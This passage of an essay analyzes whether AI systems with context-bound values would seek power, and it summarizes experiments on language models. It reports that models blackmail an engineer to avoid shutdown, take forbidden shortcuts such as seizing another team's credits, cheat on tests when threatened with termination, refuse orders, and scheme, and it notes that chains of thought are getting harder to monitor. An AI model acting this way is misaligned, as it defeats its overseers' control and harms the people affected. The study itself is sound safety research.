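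Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They grant that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the means it will lack is the goal itself, because the agent then fails only after it has stopped having the goal. The critic answers that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it will still exist and have that goal when the failure comes.

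The critic seems to be right, at least about goals with broad content. Letting the goal lapse defeats it if Marian wants on the first day for the wall to be blue on the second, whatever she wants by then, but not if she only wants to paint for as long as she feels like it. Another commenter on the paper described the same distinction as one between agents that add up future outcomes by the values they have at the start and agents that use the values they have at each later time. An agent that judges by its starting values will usually protect them. Even an agent that plans only two steps ahead has some reason to, since a changed goal could lead to a worse second step, unless the new goal would lead to the same step anyway.

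To the extent that the timing argument succeeds, it weakens the reply about keeping rival values inactive. On this view, an AI that walks into the office and stops caring about diamonds has made no mistake, so we can't infer from its rationality that it will stay in the mine. The argument weakens the reply about lasting steps much less, because a contract for diamonds is an ordinary means to what the AI wants now and works whether or not the AI remains interested. Some of the paper's reasoning could be stretched to cover this case, since the AI would no longer have the goal when the diamonds failed to arrive if it hadn't signed the contract. But then Marian would also have no reason to hire a painter for the second day, and Southan and colleagues make an exception only for the goal itself. The timing argument doesn't affect the reply about foresight, which is a claim about what an agent can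 predict.

An inactive value also differs slightly from an abandoned goal. Someone who is asleep still has the goal of finishing a degree. If the AI in the office still has its goal about diamonds in this sense, it is failing to pursue a goal it has, and the timing argument does not apply. If having a goal requires that the goal influence present decisions, the AI loses its goal when it enters the office and regains it when it leaves. Shard theory defines a value as an influence on decisions in certain contexts, which fits either description.

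Even if the paper's argument fully succeeds, it shows only that an agent can rationally give up its goals, not that it will. Southan says that the paper has a narrow target and that an AI could preserve its goals for other reasons. Training could provide one such reason. If an AI often has to start a task in one context, switch to another, and return to the first to finish, training will reward it for leaving instructions, reservations and saved work that survive the interruption, whatever it cares about in between. An AI whose training tasks each stayed within a single context would not be trained to do this.

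## Whether means-end reasoning learned in one context carries over to others

Even an active value with broad content won't lead an agent to seek power unless the agent works out that power would help. The AI in the mine saves money only if it sees that money would get it more diamonds. It may have learned to reason from ends to means in another context, such as planning experiments, but may never do so when it wants diamonds. This second form of the objection challenges the premise that an agent acting on its active values recognizes and chooses means in the shared core.

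Three things could carry over from experiments to diamonds:

- knowledge that resources are useful, such as the fact that money buys drills;
- skill at planning, which is the ability to start from a wanted outcome and find steps that lead to it;
- the tendency to plan for a particular value, so that when the value is active the AI looks for such steps instead of doing what it usually does.

People often have the knowledge and skill to plan in a given context without tending to do so. Someone who plans supply chains for a living may still go to the supermarket without a list.

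Suppose that in a new context an AI has a 95 percent chance of knowing that a spare machine would help, a 10 percent chance of looking for a way to get one, and a 90 percent chance of finding a way if it looks. If these are independent, it gets the machine about 9 percent of the time. Perfect knowledge and skill would raise this only to 10 percent, but raising just the chance of looking to 90 percent would raise it to 77 percent. Language models already know a lot about how resources are useful, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely an AI is to plan in new contexts.

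A developer could measure the AI's knowledge, skill and tendency separately. To test knowledge, they could ask it which resources would help it manage a calendar. To test skill, they could tell it to plan how to get those resources. To test the tendency, they would have to give it a calendar to manage without mentioning resources, and watch what it does.

### Strategies that involve no search

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes two extremes that a trained agent could fall between. At one extreme, the agent first learns actions that lead directly to reward, then learns actions that lead to situations where it already knows what to do. For example, a coding agent might have learned to read the log to find an error, to edit the line once it has found the error, and to rerun the tests after the edit. Each step makes sense in its own situation, and the agent never has to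 think about passing the tests.

Such an agent does no means-end reasoning, so it has none to carry over. Suppose it has also learned to reserve a second machine when it runs experiments. That step belongs to a different tree, so the agent will take it while debugging only if the network treats the two situations as similar, which doesn't depend on whether a second machine would help with debugging.

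At the other extreme, the agent has a detailed world model and searches for plans with good predicted outcomes. According to the review, it is harder to see how policy gradients would produce this kind of agent, because it's unclear how they would improve a general search instead of adding more habits. This doubt doesn't apply to systems like the game-playing program MuZero, whose designers built in search. It applies less to language models, which learn ways of planning from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement only has to make the models use them more often.

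The usual version of shard theory falls somewhere in between, since the shards share a planner but their bids are habits. If diamonds were always within reach during training, the diamond shard could succeed with bids that amount to "pick that up", and reinforcement would never have strengthened a bid for a longer search. Even if the planner were excellent at raising money for experiments, the diamond shard might use it only to pick up diamonds.

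In an online debate about power-seeking, one participant gave the example of a capable programming agent that recognizes, in theory, that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing some software. When someone asks it for code, it still starts thinking about code. Training has shaped it to do the kinds of things that produce good code rather than to maximize the probability that the code gets written. The participant compared it to a person who finds an argument for seizing power logically sound but isn't moved by it. Somewhat similarly, human experts often see the right step at once where a novice would have to reason it out.

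The same participant granted that people could not have reached the Moon this way. An opponent in the debate added that fierce competition is a better guide to what works than everyday life, and that an AI without any pull toward power would be too weak for what people want from it. That may be true of the systems that eventually win out, but we can't infer from it what a particular AI will do when given a routine coding task.

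The example is also too easy because it uses world takeover. The protection is weaker against ordinary requests, such as asking for a larger test machine, than against unusual ways of getting power, and most of the dangerous ways are unusual. The same is true of Heylighen's argument about plausible steps.

### Planning in the service of a virtue

An AI could plan skillfully for all of its values and still have little use for power, if those values only ever required small tasks. The writer who opened the forum discussion of virtue-motivated AI imagined an AI that tries to be a good friend. This sometimes involves organizing a birthday party, which takes means-end reasoning about guests, a room and a cake. But the AI organizes the party because a good friend would do so now, not to bring about as much friendship as possible.

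The writer thought this might make mistakes in training less dangerous. If developers want an AI to maximize human flourishing and it learns a slightly wrong idea of flourishing, its best plan may begin with taking over the world. It's much less obvious why an AI with a slightly wrong idea of loyal friendship would need to take over.

In this picture, knowledge and planning skill carry over completely, but how much power would help depends on the task that follows from the value. One commenter pointed out that easy tasks with a clear end give the planner no reason to take over anything, but difficult or unbounded ones might. For example, a good friend of someone with an incurable disease might set the planner to work on a cure, and almost any resource would be useful for that. The original writer answered that a virtue can also restrict which actions the planner considers, so a loyal friend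 would presumably not steal a laboratory to find the cure.

Another commenter objected that more power would help an AI pursue almost any virtue. For example, an AI that wanted to be an equal partner with others could gain a great deal of power and then enforce equality on everyone. But that AI would value equality in the world rather than its own conduct as a partner.

A more serious difficulty is making sure the planner keeps serving the virtue. If developers knew how to do that, they could probably use the same method to keep a planner serving its users, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to do. The virtue-driven agent therefore illustrates how an AI could plan without generally seeking power, but it gives little reason to expect that training will produce such an AI.

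### Why the tendency to plan might spread

One participant in that discussion compared two ways of writing a program. A programmer can write separate code for each situation and add exceptions where they seem wise. Nothing in such a program leads it toward power unless somebody writes it in, but each additional situation takes more work. A chess program instead uses one search and one table of piece values. The table doesn't clearly determine any single move, but it influences nearly all of them, including moves in positions nobody anticipated.

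Developers want general AI systems to handle situations they weren't trained for, which requires something like the chess program's shared planning machinery. This is a strong argument that planning skill carries over to new contexts, but a weaker argument that the tendency to plan does, since a system can have a shared planner without using it.

Means-end reasoning could also spread if training strengthens it in many contexts, as a general habit of reserving computing time could. Suppose an AI's log-odds of planning in a context are the sum of a general part and a part specific to that context. The log-odds start at −3, about a 5 percent chance of planning. Training raises them to 2, or 88 percent, in every context it covers, and each update moves both parts by the same amount.

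| Contexts in training | Rise in the general part | Rise in each specific part | Chance of planning in a new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 38% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 82% |

After an AI trains in nine contexts, most of its tendency to plan is general rather than tied to any one context, so it plans almost as often in a tenth context as in those nine. This assumes that planning helped in all nine and that the network treats planning about experiments and planning about diamonds as the same kind of activity.

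The second assumption is fairly plausible for language models. Many of them reason in text, called a chain of thought, before answering or acting. The question "what would make this easier?" uses the same words on any subject, and listing and comparing options follows the same steps. If reinforcement strengthens these habits in programming, they could well appear in conversations about weddings too.

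In an early 2026 online discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one respondent said that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, because they don't maximize anything and don't treat reward as their goal. But the respondent expected that later systems would by default come to maximize some goal or collection of goals as they became more intelligent and reflected more. On this view, shard theory is useful until that change happens, and delaying it could itself be a safety strategy.

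The respondent cited no experiments, and greater reflection could instead lead a model to plan more often for all its values, including those that oppose taking power. Still, the respondent identified a weakness in the case against transfer. An agent may fail to use its planner for some value only because it has never thought about that value, and reflection could quickly change this.

Chains of thought are also an imperfect way to find out. If a model writes about getting more access, that is good evidence that it considered doing so, but a chain of thought that never mentions access is much weaker evidence that it didn't. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder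 to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Some versions of shard theory would make the tendency to plan less of an obstacle. According to *Shard Theory*, an online overview, a shard in a large network may be intelligent enough to negotiate with other shards. Such a shard would presumably look for ways to serve its own ends without needing a habit to trigger planning. But if each shard did its own planning, skill learned by one might not be available to another. A single shared planner would let the skill carry over easily, but whether shards would tend to use it would remain in doubt.

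A commenter on *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* argues that even ordinary shards might come to use predictions, because a shard steers most effectively toward whatever reinforced it when it is sensitive to how the agent's choices lead there. Training should therefore favor shards that respond to predicted outcomes. This argument is most convincing where fixed strategies often fail, because looking further ahead earns little extra reward where they nearly always work.

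### Hard tasks and wider search

How much a wider search earns depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose that looking beyond the usual steps costs 0.05 in time and effort, and that success is worth 1:

| | Chance of success with the usual steps | Chance of success after a wider search | Net gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine bug | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Open-ended problem | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.35 |

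Training on routine bugs would weaken the tendency to search widely, and training on open-ended problems would strengthen it. An AI that trained on both might learn to search widely only when the usual steps fail. That rule isn't specific to programming, so it could easily carry over to other values. The AI in the mine would then pick up diamonds in the usual way while there were plenty, and start thinking about money, permits and other mines when the diamonds ran out.

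If an AI applies means-end reasoning in a new context only when its usual steps fail, tests on easy tasks could make it look safer than it is. A better test would place the AI in a context unlike its training, block the usual steps, and leave open both a permitted way to get help and a way to take power without permission. If the AI used neither, that would be some evidence that means-end reasoning doesn't carry over, at least if the AI had shown elsewhere that it could use both.

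### How far trained good conduct carries over

Some of the most detailed evidence on what carries over between contexts comes from attempts to train good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations without tools, and the good conduct the models learned there did not reliably carry over to the tests, where they acted on their own and could send emails.

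They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of training data are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Added training data | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI faces a similar temptation and resists it | about 30 million | 15% |
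| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data differed most from the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests, and the model trained on it did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and without this rewriting the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

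In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, which cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. They also added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations and varied the instructions more. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior in the tests improved faster than with the plain conversations. Training in varied contexts seems to have helped good conduct carry over, as the log-odds example would predict, although nobody has shown that the network works as that example describes.

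In a less encouraging report from Anthropic, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

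These findings are compatible. A method that makes a model less deceptive on one benchmark and then on another has carried over to a new test of the same problem. Lindsey's remark is about character, which ought to affect behavior in situations that have little in common. Kutasov and colleagues found both patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost never resorted to blackmail in tests that resembled the dilemmas Anthropic had trained it on, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

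### Why conduct is an indirect guide to planning

Tests of how well good conduct carries over to new contexts don't show whether means-end reasoning carries over about as well, because they measure what the model finally does. A model can stop blackmailing people either because it no longer looks for ways to survive or because it finds them and rejects them.

Sample responses that Kutasov and colleagues published suggest that training on the advice data changed how a model judged its options more than which options it thought of. Before this training, the model, which had been instructed to serve American interests, reasoned that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so, and chose blackmail. After the training, it still listed blackmail and preserving itself by technical means as options. It rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate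 decision. Its only comment on the technical option was that it had no access to systems beyond email.

The scenarios also supplied much of the plan by giving the model a strong goal, a threat to that goal and compromising information about the person responsible. A model that uses this information has shown that it can recognize a means it has been given, which is easier than finding one during a task such as arranging a calendar.

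Planning may also carry over to new contexts more than good conduct does. Kutasov and colleagues note that AI companies are rapidly adding environments for training capabilities, and warn that standard safety data may not generalize as well as it used to. Planning helps in most of those environments, so training should make the tendency to plan fairly general, while restraint that a model learns mainly in conversation could remain limited to conversation. An AI that carried its planning but not its restraint into a new context would be more dangerous than one that carried over neither.

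Kutasov and colleagues, however, suspect that the model behaved badly in their tests because it took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. In the sabotage test, it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model learned to reason about its survival as part of a character, rather than learning to do so on one kind of task and then applying this to another. It could then reason this way in any situation that looked enough like that character's story.

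## Whether separate values would accumulate power together

Even an AI that recognizes in every context that power is useful may not accumulate much of it. The argument's last premise is that the AI's separate choices add up. They might cancel out, for example if the AI saves money while one value is active and spends it as soon as another takes over.

### Means that one value can use up

Whether the choices add up depends partly on what the AI gathers. The AI uses up money and computing time, so an hour of computing time used for an experiment isn't available for debugging. But continued operation and most information can serve several values at once. If the AI learns a network's layout while fixing a bug, it still knows the layout when it runs an experiment.

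A simple model illustrates the difference. Suppose an AI has *k* values, exactly one is active at each step, and each is equally likely to be active next. At each step the AI receives 1 unit of money. It can spend the unit on the active value, or save it and have 3 units at the next step, when it will spend all its savings on whichever value is active then. The AI foresees this and judges by its present value. Since that value has a 1/*k* chance of being active again, saving is worth 3/*k* to it:

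| Number of values | Worth of saving 1 unit | Does the AI save? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | Indifferent |
| 5 | 0.6 | No |
| 20 | 0.15 | No |

With five values, the AI never saves, even though saving would serve all five better. If it always saved its new unit and spent only what it had saved a step earlier, it would spend 3 units per step instead of 1, and each value would average 0.6 per step instead of 0.2.

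This result depends heavily on how often the AI changes context. If the same value has a 0.8 probability of staying active, saving is worth 2.4 no matter how many other values there are. An AI that spends weeks on one kind of project would therefore have good reason to save.

The problem is much smaller for continued operation. Suppose the AI can give up 1 unit to avoid a shutdown and run for 20 more steps, and each value gains 1 unit at every step when it is active. With five values, each can expect to be active for about four of those steps, so avoiding the shutdown is worth 4 units to the currently active value. This benefit also shrinks as the number of values grows, but it at least matches the unit given up for as many as 20 values, while saving money did so for only three.

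Part of the advantage comes from the longer period. A machine that earned 1 unit at every step would do as well, as long as the AI never sold it. But the AI could sell the machine in one context and leave nothing for the next. It can't sell its own continued operation, only put it at risk, for example by doing something that gets it shut down.

The calculation also assumes that the AI does no harm to the present value while other values are active. If the AI undid 0.3 of what the present value favors at each of the other 16 steps, the loss would be 4.8, and the present value would favor the shutdown.

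Information, like continued operation, can serve values in many contexts if it is general enough. Knowing how to write better code helps in many contexts, but knowing where a seam of diamonds lies may help in only one. Some information also stops being useful once the AI acts on it, as when the AI exploits a security flaw and the owner then fixes the flaw. The AI doesn't use up its access to a system by logging in with a password, but if it misuses that access in one context, someone may revoke it in all of them.

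On these assumptions, the AI's separate values are most likely to share a need for continued operation and general information, and least likely to share a need for money and computing time. So the form of power-seeking that needs the least coordination among them is holding on to what the AI already has, including its ability to keep running.

### Separate agents with one budget

Experiments on teams of AI agents provide a rough analogy. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers who shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs. Either one agent managed everyone's jobs, or each researcher had a separate agent. The scores are percentages of the most valuable set of jobs that the budget allowed:

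| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams scored lower, and this was especially associated with spending on jobs that never finished. An AI whose values take turns could waste money similarly, by paying for half of an experiment in one context and spending the rest of the money on something else in the next.

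The agents coped better without messages in another environment, where they booked urgent patients into a full clinic and could all read the same patient notes. For four of the five models tested, agents that couldn't message one another did at least as well as agents that could. Paliskara and colleagues point out that the notes allow implicit communication. A single AI's memory could let its values communicate in the same way.

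The teams also needed surprisingly little coordination. When the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to get the most total value from the budget, teams of Claude agents serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent, even if the lead could only give advice. An AI's planner might play a similar role, but in shard theory it works only for the values that are active. The comparison is also loose because the separate agents were all active at once and each initially knew only its own user's request.

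### The values handshake

An AI with many values might coordinate them through what Turner calls a values handshake. *Values handshakes*, a glossary entry on an online forum, credits the idea to the writer Scott Alexander, who imagined an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war between them would use up resources and could destroy either one, so they have reason to trade instead.

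In Turner's diamond story, the handshake happens inside one AI, among the values active at the time. The AI notices that its values interfere with each other. It then adopts a joint policy that is better than the present arrangement by the standard of each of those values, and ends up with a single utility function that is active everywhere. In a later discussion, Turner described an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs at work. If it stopped daydreaming, it could end up with more of both. In the saving model, the joint policy would be to save every new unit.

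*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, describes how a similar deal could work between two parties who can veto each other. John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John therefore vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

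John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they sign a contract. With some probability John gives up his veto on the first swap, and with some other probability David gives up his on the second. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the pair will have a reason to sign such contracts until their choices fit one utility function.

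The argument assumes that the two expect the same offers and that their bargaining doesn't break down. It also assumes that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they swap pizzas, though Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could provide the foresight. A critic replied that an agent with incomplete preferences can keep them incomplete and still avoid leaving itself worse off if it uses a different rule for making choices over time. Turner doubts that shards will be intelligent subagents with vetoes. If they work more like reflexes, they can't negotiate, and he has acknowledged a substantial gap in shard theory between simple reflexes and values that bargain.

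If a handshake did succeed, it would bring the AI quite close to having a single goal. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider an agent that acts for several people and follows a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. If the people have the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utility functions:

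w₁ · U₁ + w₂ · U₂ + …

These weights are fixed, whereas the weights wᵢ(c) in the scoring model depend on the context. After a full handshake, the values would therefore no longer be context-bound. The AI might still do most of its diamond-related work in mines, but only because diamonds are easier to get there.

Critch and Russell show that the weights should shift if the people have different beliefs. In their example, Alice is 90 percent sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30, so splitting it gives each of them 20. If the agent instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects to get 27. But the values in one AI probably rely on the same world model, so fixed weights seem the better guide unless each value comes with its own predictions.

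The agreement must also hold while most of the values behind it are inactive. In the saving model with five values, suppose a single failure to save ends the policy for good. By saving, the active value gives up 1 now and gains an average of 0.4 at each later step. This is worthwhile if the AI has more than about a 71 percent chance of continuing after each step, since 0.4 × 0.71/(1 − 0.71) is about 1. This holds even if the AI counts only the active value's gains, because a lapse would leave that value with less money in its own future turns. But the AI has to treat one lapse as a sign of what it will do later, as people do in Ainslie's account of self-control.

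In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie applies the idea of "limited warfare" to any parties who share some goals but not all. For example, a couple may disagree about whether to vacation in the mountains or at the shore, but neither wants to spoil the trip by fighting. An AI's values could be in a similar position if they all favored continued operation but conflicted over money.

### Soares's objections

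Two of the objections that Nate Soares, an AI researcher, raised to the diamond story concern the handshake. One is that the AI may not settle on diamonds. To learn to think, it must train on tasks that require thinking, and these would also strengthen goals such as understanding the world and using memory efficiently. Turner replied that an AI deciding mainly on the basis of diamonds would reject any utility function that it expected to produce no diamonds.

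Soares also argues that the result depends on exactly how the AI resolves its internal conflicts. For example, people often care more about someone in front of them than about strangers far away. On reflection, they might decide to care more about the strangers or less about the person nearby. People also don't always follow their stronger feeling. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and eventually side with the unease. Turner agrees that the process seems sensitive in some ways and needs more serious study, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

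These are good objections to the prediction that the AI will make diamonds, but weaker objections to the prediction that it will seek power. An AI that settled on understanding the world would still benefit from information, computing time and continued operation. The sensitivity matters more for values that oppose power-seeking, because reflection could either strengthen or remove them.

The timing of the handshake could also matter. Suppose the AI with values for passing tests and for sharing settles its policy on computing time overnight, when nobody is waiting and the value for sharing is inactive. It will then decide to keep its allocations, perhaps even when people are waiting. If it settles the policy while both values are active and equally weighted, it will release the allocations, even overnight.

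One commenter suggested that reflection is a context like any other, so developers could reward an AI for reaching good conclusions when it reflects. Another expected the outcome of reflection to depend mainly on the few values most closely tied to planning, such as a value for science or for power. The two ideas are compatible, since training could affect which values are tied to planning, but neither commenter offered experimental evidence.

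### The coordination dilemma

The argument that context-bound values lead to power-seeking therefore faces a dilemma. If the values coordinate, the AI's choices will build on one another, but it will also move toward a single utility function. The case for power-seeking then becomes much the same as Omohundro's and Bostrom's, and the context-bound values mostly explain where the utility function came from. If the values don't coordinate, the AI may spend on one value what it gathered for another, so its efforts to gain power may not build on one another.

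The dilemma is weakest for means that several values can share. An AI doesn't need a joint policy to keep running or to remember what it has learned, so these can add up while its values remain separate. Coordination can also be partial. Turner expects that an agent wouldn't use much computation to work out a policy for strange situations it doesn't expect to meet, so it might coordinate its values only in its usual work.

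Coordination does not always increase power-seeking either. In the computing example, including the value for sharing made the AI release its allocation even when nobody was waiting. Full coordination makes an AI more consistent, but whether it consistently seeks power depends on what its values favor when weighed together.

### A habit without a common plan

A learned disposition to seek power might lead an AI to accumulate power across contexts without any coordination among its values. In the saving model with five values, spending a unit is worth 1 and saving it is worth 0.6. A disposition that added more than 0.4 to the score for saving would lead the AI to save in every context.

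But the AI will accumulate much only if the disposition also limits its spending. Suppose it takes in 1 unit at each step and then spends a fixed share of everything it has. If savings don't grow on their own, the amount left over levels off:

| Share spent at each step | Amount left over in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |

Training could easily strengthen an AI's habit of acquiring resources without strengthening a habit of keeping them. An AI that reserves a machine usually earns its reward by using it, not by leaving it idle. Money may be different, since tasks with a budget often reward an AI for having some left at the end.

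Even a habit of both acquiring and keeping resources would produce rather disorganized power-seeking. The AI might make overlapping reservations for machines, which would be a nuisance to people who needed them, or collect passwords for systems it never uses. But gaining control of a company requires many steps that are useful only in combination, and an AI that habitually takes each opportunity as it comes is unlikely to carry them out in the right order.

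A disposition that worked as a goal could produce them, but the AI would then be pursuing the same goal in nearly every context. That is close to the first side of the dilemma, except that training would have produced the common goal directly, whether or not the AI's other values supported it.

Scattered gains could still become dangerous later. In the saving model, the AI had little reason to save because another value would probably be active when it spent the money. But if it saves out of habit, whichever value is active later can use everything the AI has gathered. For example, an AI might gain access to a dozen systems over a year of routine tasks without planning to use them together. If a value that could use all twelve later became active, the AI would need to make such a plan only once.

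## What experiments on language models show

Suppose a language model keeps a machine after its user has asked for it back. The model might have one stable goal that it pursues in every context. It might have inferred that the machine would help with whichever value is active at the moment. It might have learned a disposition to seek power, and keep machines even when it has no use for them. Or it might have a habit that it learned on very similar tasks and shows only on those.

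An experimenter who can't see the model's reasons can still change the situation and count how often the model seeks power. The four accounts predict different results:

| | New kind of task | Success matters more | Power no longer helps with the task | Clear instruction against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stable goal | Seeks power wherever it seems safe to | Little change | Little change | May wait for a better chance |
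| Fresh reasoning for each active value | Seeks power wherever it helps | Increases, if success requires power | Stops | Decreases, if a value for obeying is active |
| Learned disposition | Seeks power in most tasks | Little change | Continues | Decreases, but some remains |
| Local habit | Seeks power only where the task resembles its training | Depends on the wording | Continues if the situation looks the same | Depends on the wording |

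Experiments that make power useless to a model are especially informative, because power-seeking should then stop only if the model works out anew in each situation whether power is useful. Comparisons of one model across contexts also matter more than comparisons between models, because the argument about context-bound values concerns how a single model behaves as its situation changes. Two models may behave differently just because their developers trained them differently.

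The predictions are approximate. A model whose stable goal is to finish whatever its user asks would look the same as one that reasons afresh for each active value. A model could also reason in some contexts and follow habits in others.

### Why behavior rarely reveals the goal behind it

An online essay describes someone watching a farmer. As the farmer turns the earth, sows and weeds, the observer grows surer that the farmer wants a crop, but learns little about whether the farmer will eat it or sell it. Observers learn especially little about an agent's final goal from convergent subgoals, because these serve so many goals. They also learn less when the agent can easily exchange what it gets for something else. A traveler who buys some local currency probably plans to spend it locally, but an AI that gets computing time could use it for almost anything.

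Suppose an AI whose only goal is to finish its experiment would request more computing time in 60 percent of cases, and an AI with a hidden long-term goal would do so in 70 percent. Seeing one request multiplies the odds of the hidden goal by only 1.17. Suppose also that after the project ends, the first AI would keep its machine 2 percent of the time, perhaps by oversight, and the second 40 percent of the time. Seeing the AI keep the machine multiplies the odds by 20, about as much as seeing 19 requests during the project.

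Keeping a useless machine is stronger evidence for a hidden goal than returning one is against it, because an AI that wanted to hide its goal could also return the machine and wait.

### Shortcuts that help with the task

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks of the kind a remote office assistant might do, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's resources or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. Every model did eight versions of each task three times, for 1,680 trials in total.

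The models took the shortcut in 86 trials, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. The rate also varied a great deal between versions of the tasks:

| Version | Trials with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| The same, but the rules are vague | 6.7% |
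| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The models used the permitted shortcut in 17 of 210 trials, but in only one when it was made useless. This drop is expected if the models were reasoning afresh, but not if they were acting on a strong learned disposition, since they had permission and so had little reason to hold back.

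That higher stakes made no difference might seem to count against fresh reasoning, but it doesn't count for much. In the scoring model, the advantage of the shortcut for the task is

w · (Q(shortcut) − Q(approved procedure))

where *w* is the weight on the value for completing the task. Calling success critical may raise *w*. But when the approved procedure was available, the models completed 98.9 percent of the tasks, so the difference in brackets was close to zero, and multiplying it by a larger weight would change little. A better test would raise the stakes while the approved procedure was blocked, which none of the eight versions did.

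Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the 86 cases with help from AI models. In 83 of them the shortcut was clearly aimed at the task, and in 74 of those the model had tried the approved procedure before taking the shortcut. An agent would behave this way if it searched more widely only when its usual steps failed.

In the blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took another team's credits and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the accounts later. GPT-5.5 explained that the transfer needed approval, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 had evidently noticed that it could take the credits, so a failure of means-end reasoning does not explain its restraint. It seems to have weighed the options differently, perhaps because a value for following the rules was active.

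Small changes also restrained the two Gemini models. In a follow-up on three tasks with the approved procedure blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials. Each of three changes cut this to 4 of 18: a general reminder about the rules, a statement of the specific rule, and an approved way to report that they were stuck. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with the idea that a model can have an opposing value that has little influence until something activates it.

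### Harder tasks and threats of termination

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) studied situations in which extra power would be useful but never necessary. Seven models worked as administrators of a simulated computer system on 2,800 tasks, and an AI judge looked for actions that went beyond what each task required. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to 5.6 percent per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but some of its cases were probably mistakes. In these cases, it finished one task and began the next without instructions, guessing from the task's name what to do.

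Models sought power in 8.7 percent of cases when they needed 16 to 20 turns on a task, compared with 1.0 percent when they needed five or fewer. This again suggests that models seek power when ordinary steps fail, although they are also more likely to become confused in a long task.

In half the trials, the instructions warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. If the model had a strong and stable goal of survival, this threat should have made power-seeking more common. But the uncorrected rate was 2.0 percent without the threat and 1.0 percent with it. When the instructions also said that someone would check for cheating, the rate was 2.1 percent with or without the threat.

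The models reacted differently to the same threat, which these averages don't show. GPT-5.2 cheated more on its tests, and Grok 4 more often refused an order to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired earlier failures and openly said it wanted to get above 70 percent. This was instrumental reasoning about continued operation, but it led Claude to do more of its job. A model can pursue a subgoal in the shared core without doing anything its developers would mind, if it has an acceptable way to achieve it.

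*SchemeArena* (2026), which tests models for covert misbehavior, reports that giving them an explicit long-term goal made scheming much more common, while adding pressure as well made little further difference.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

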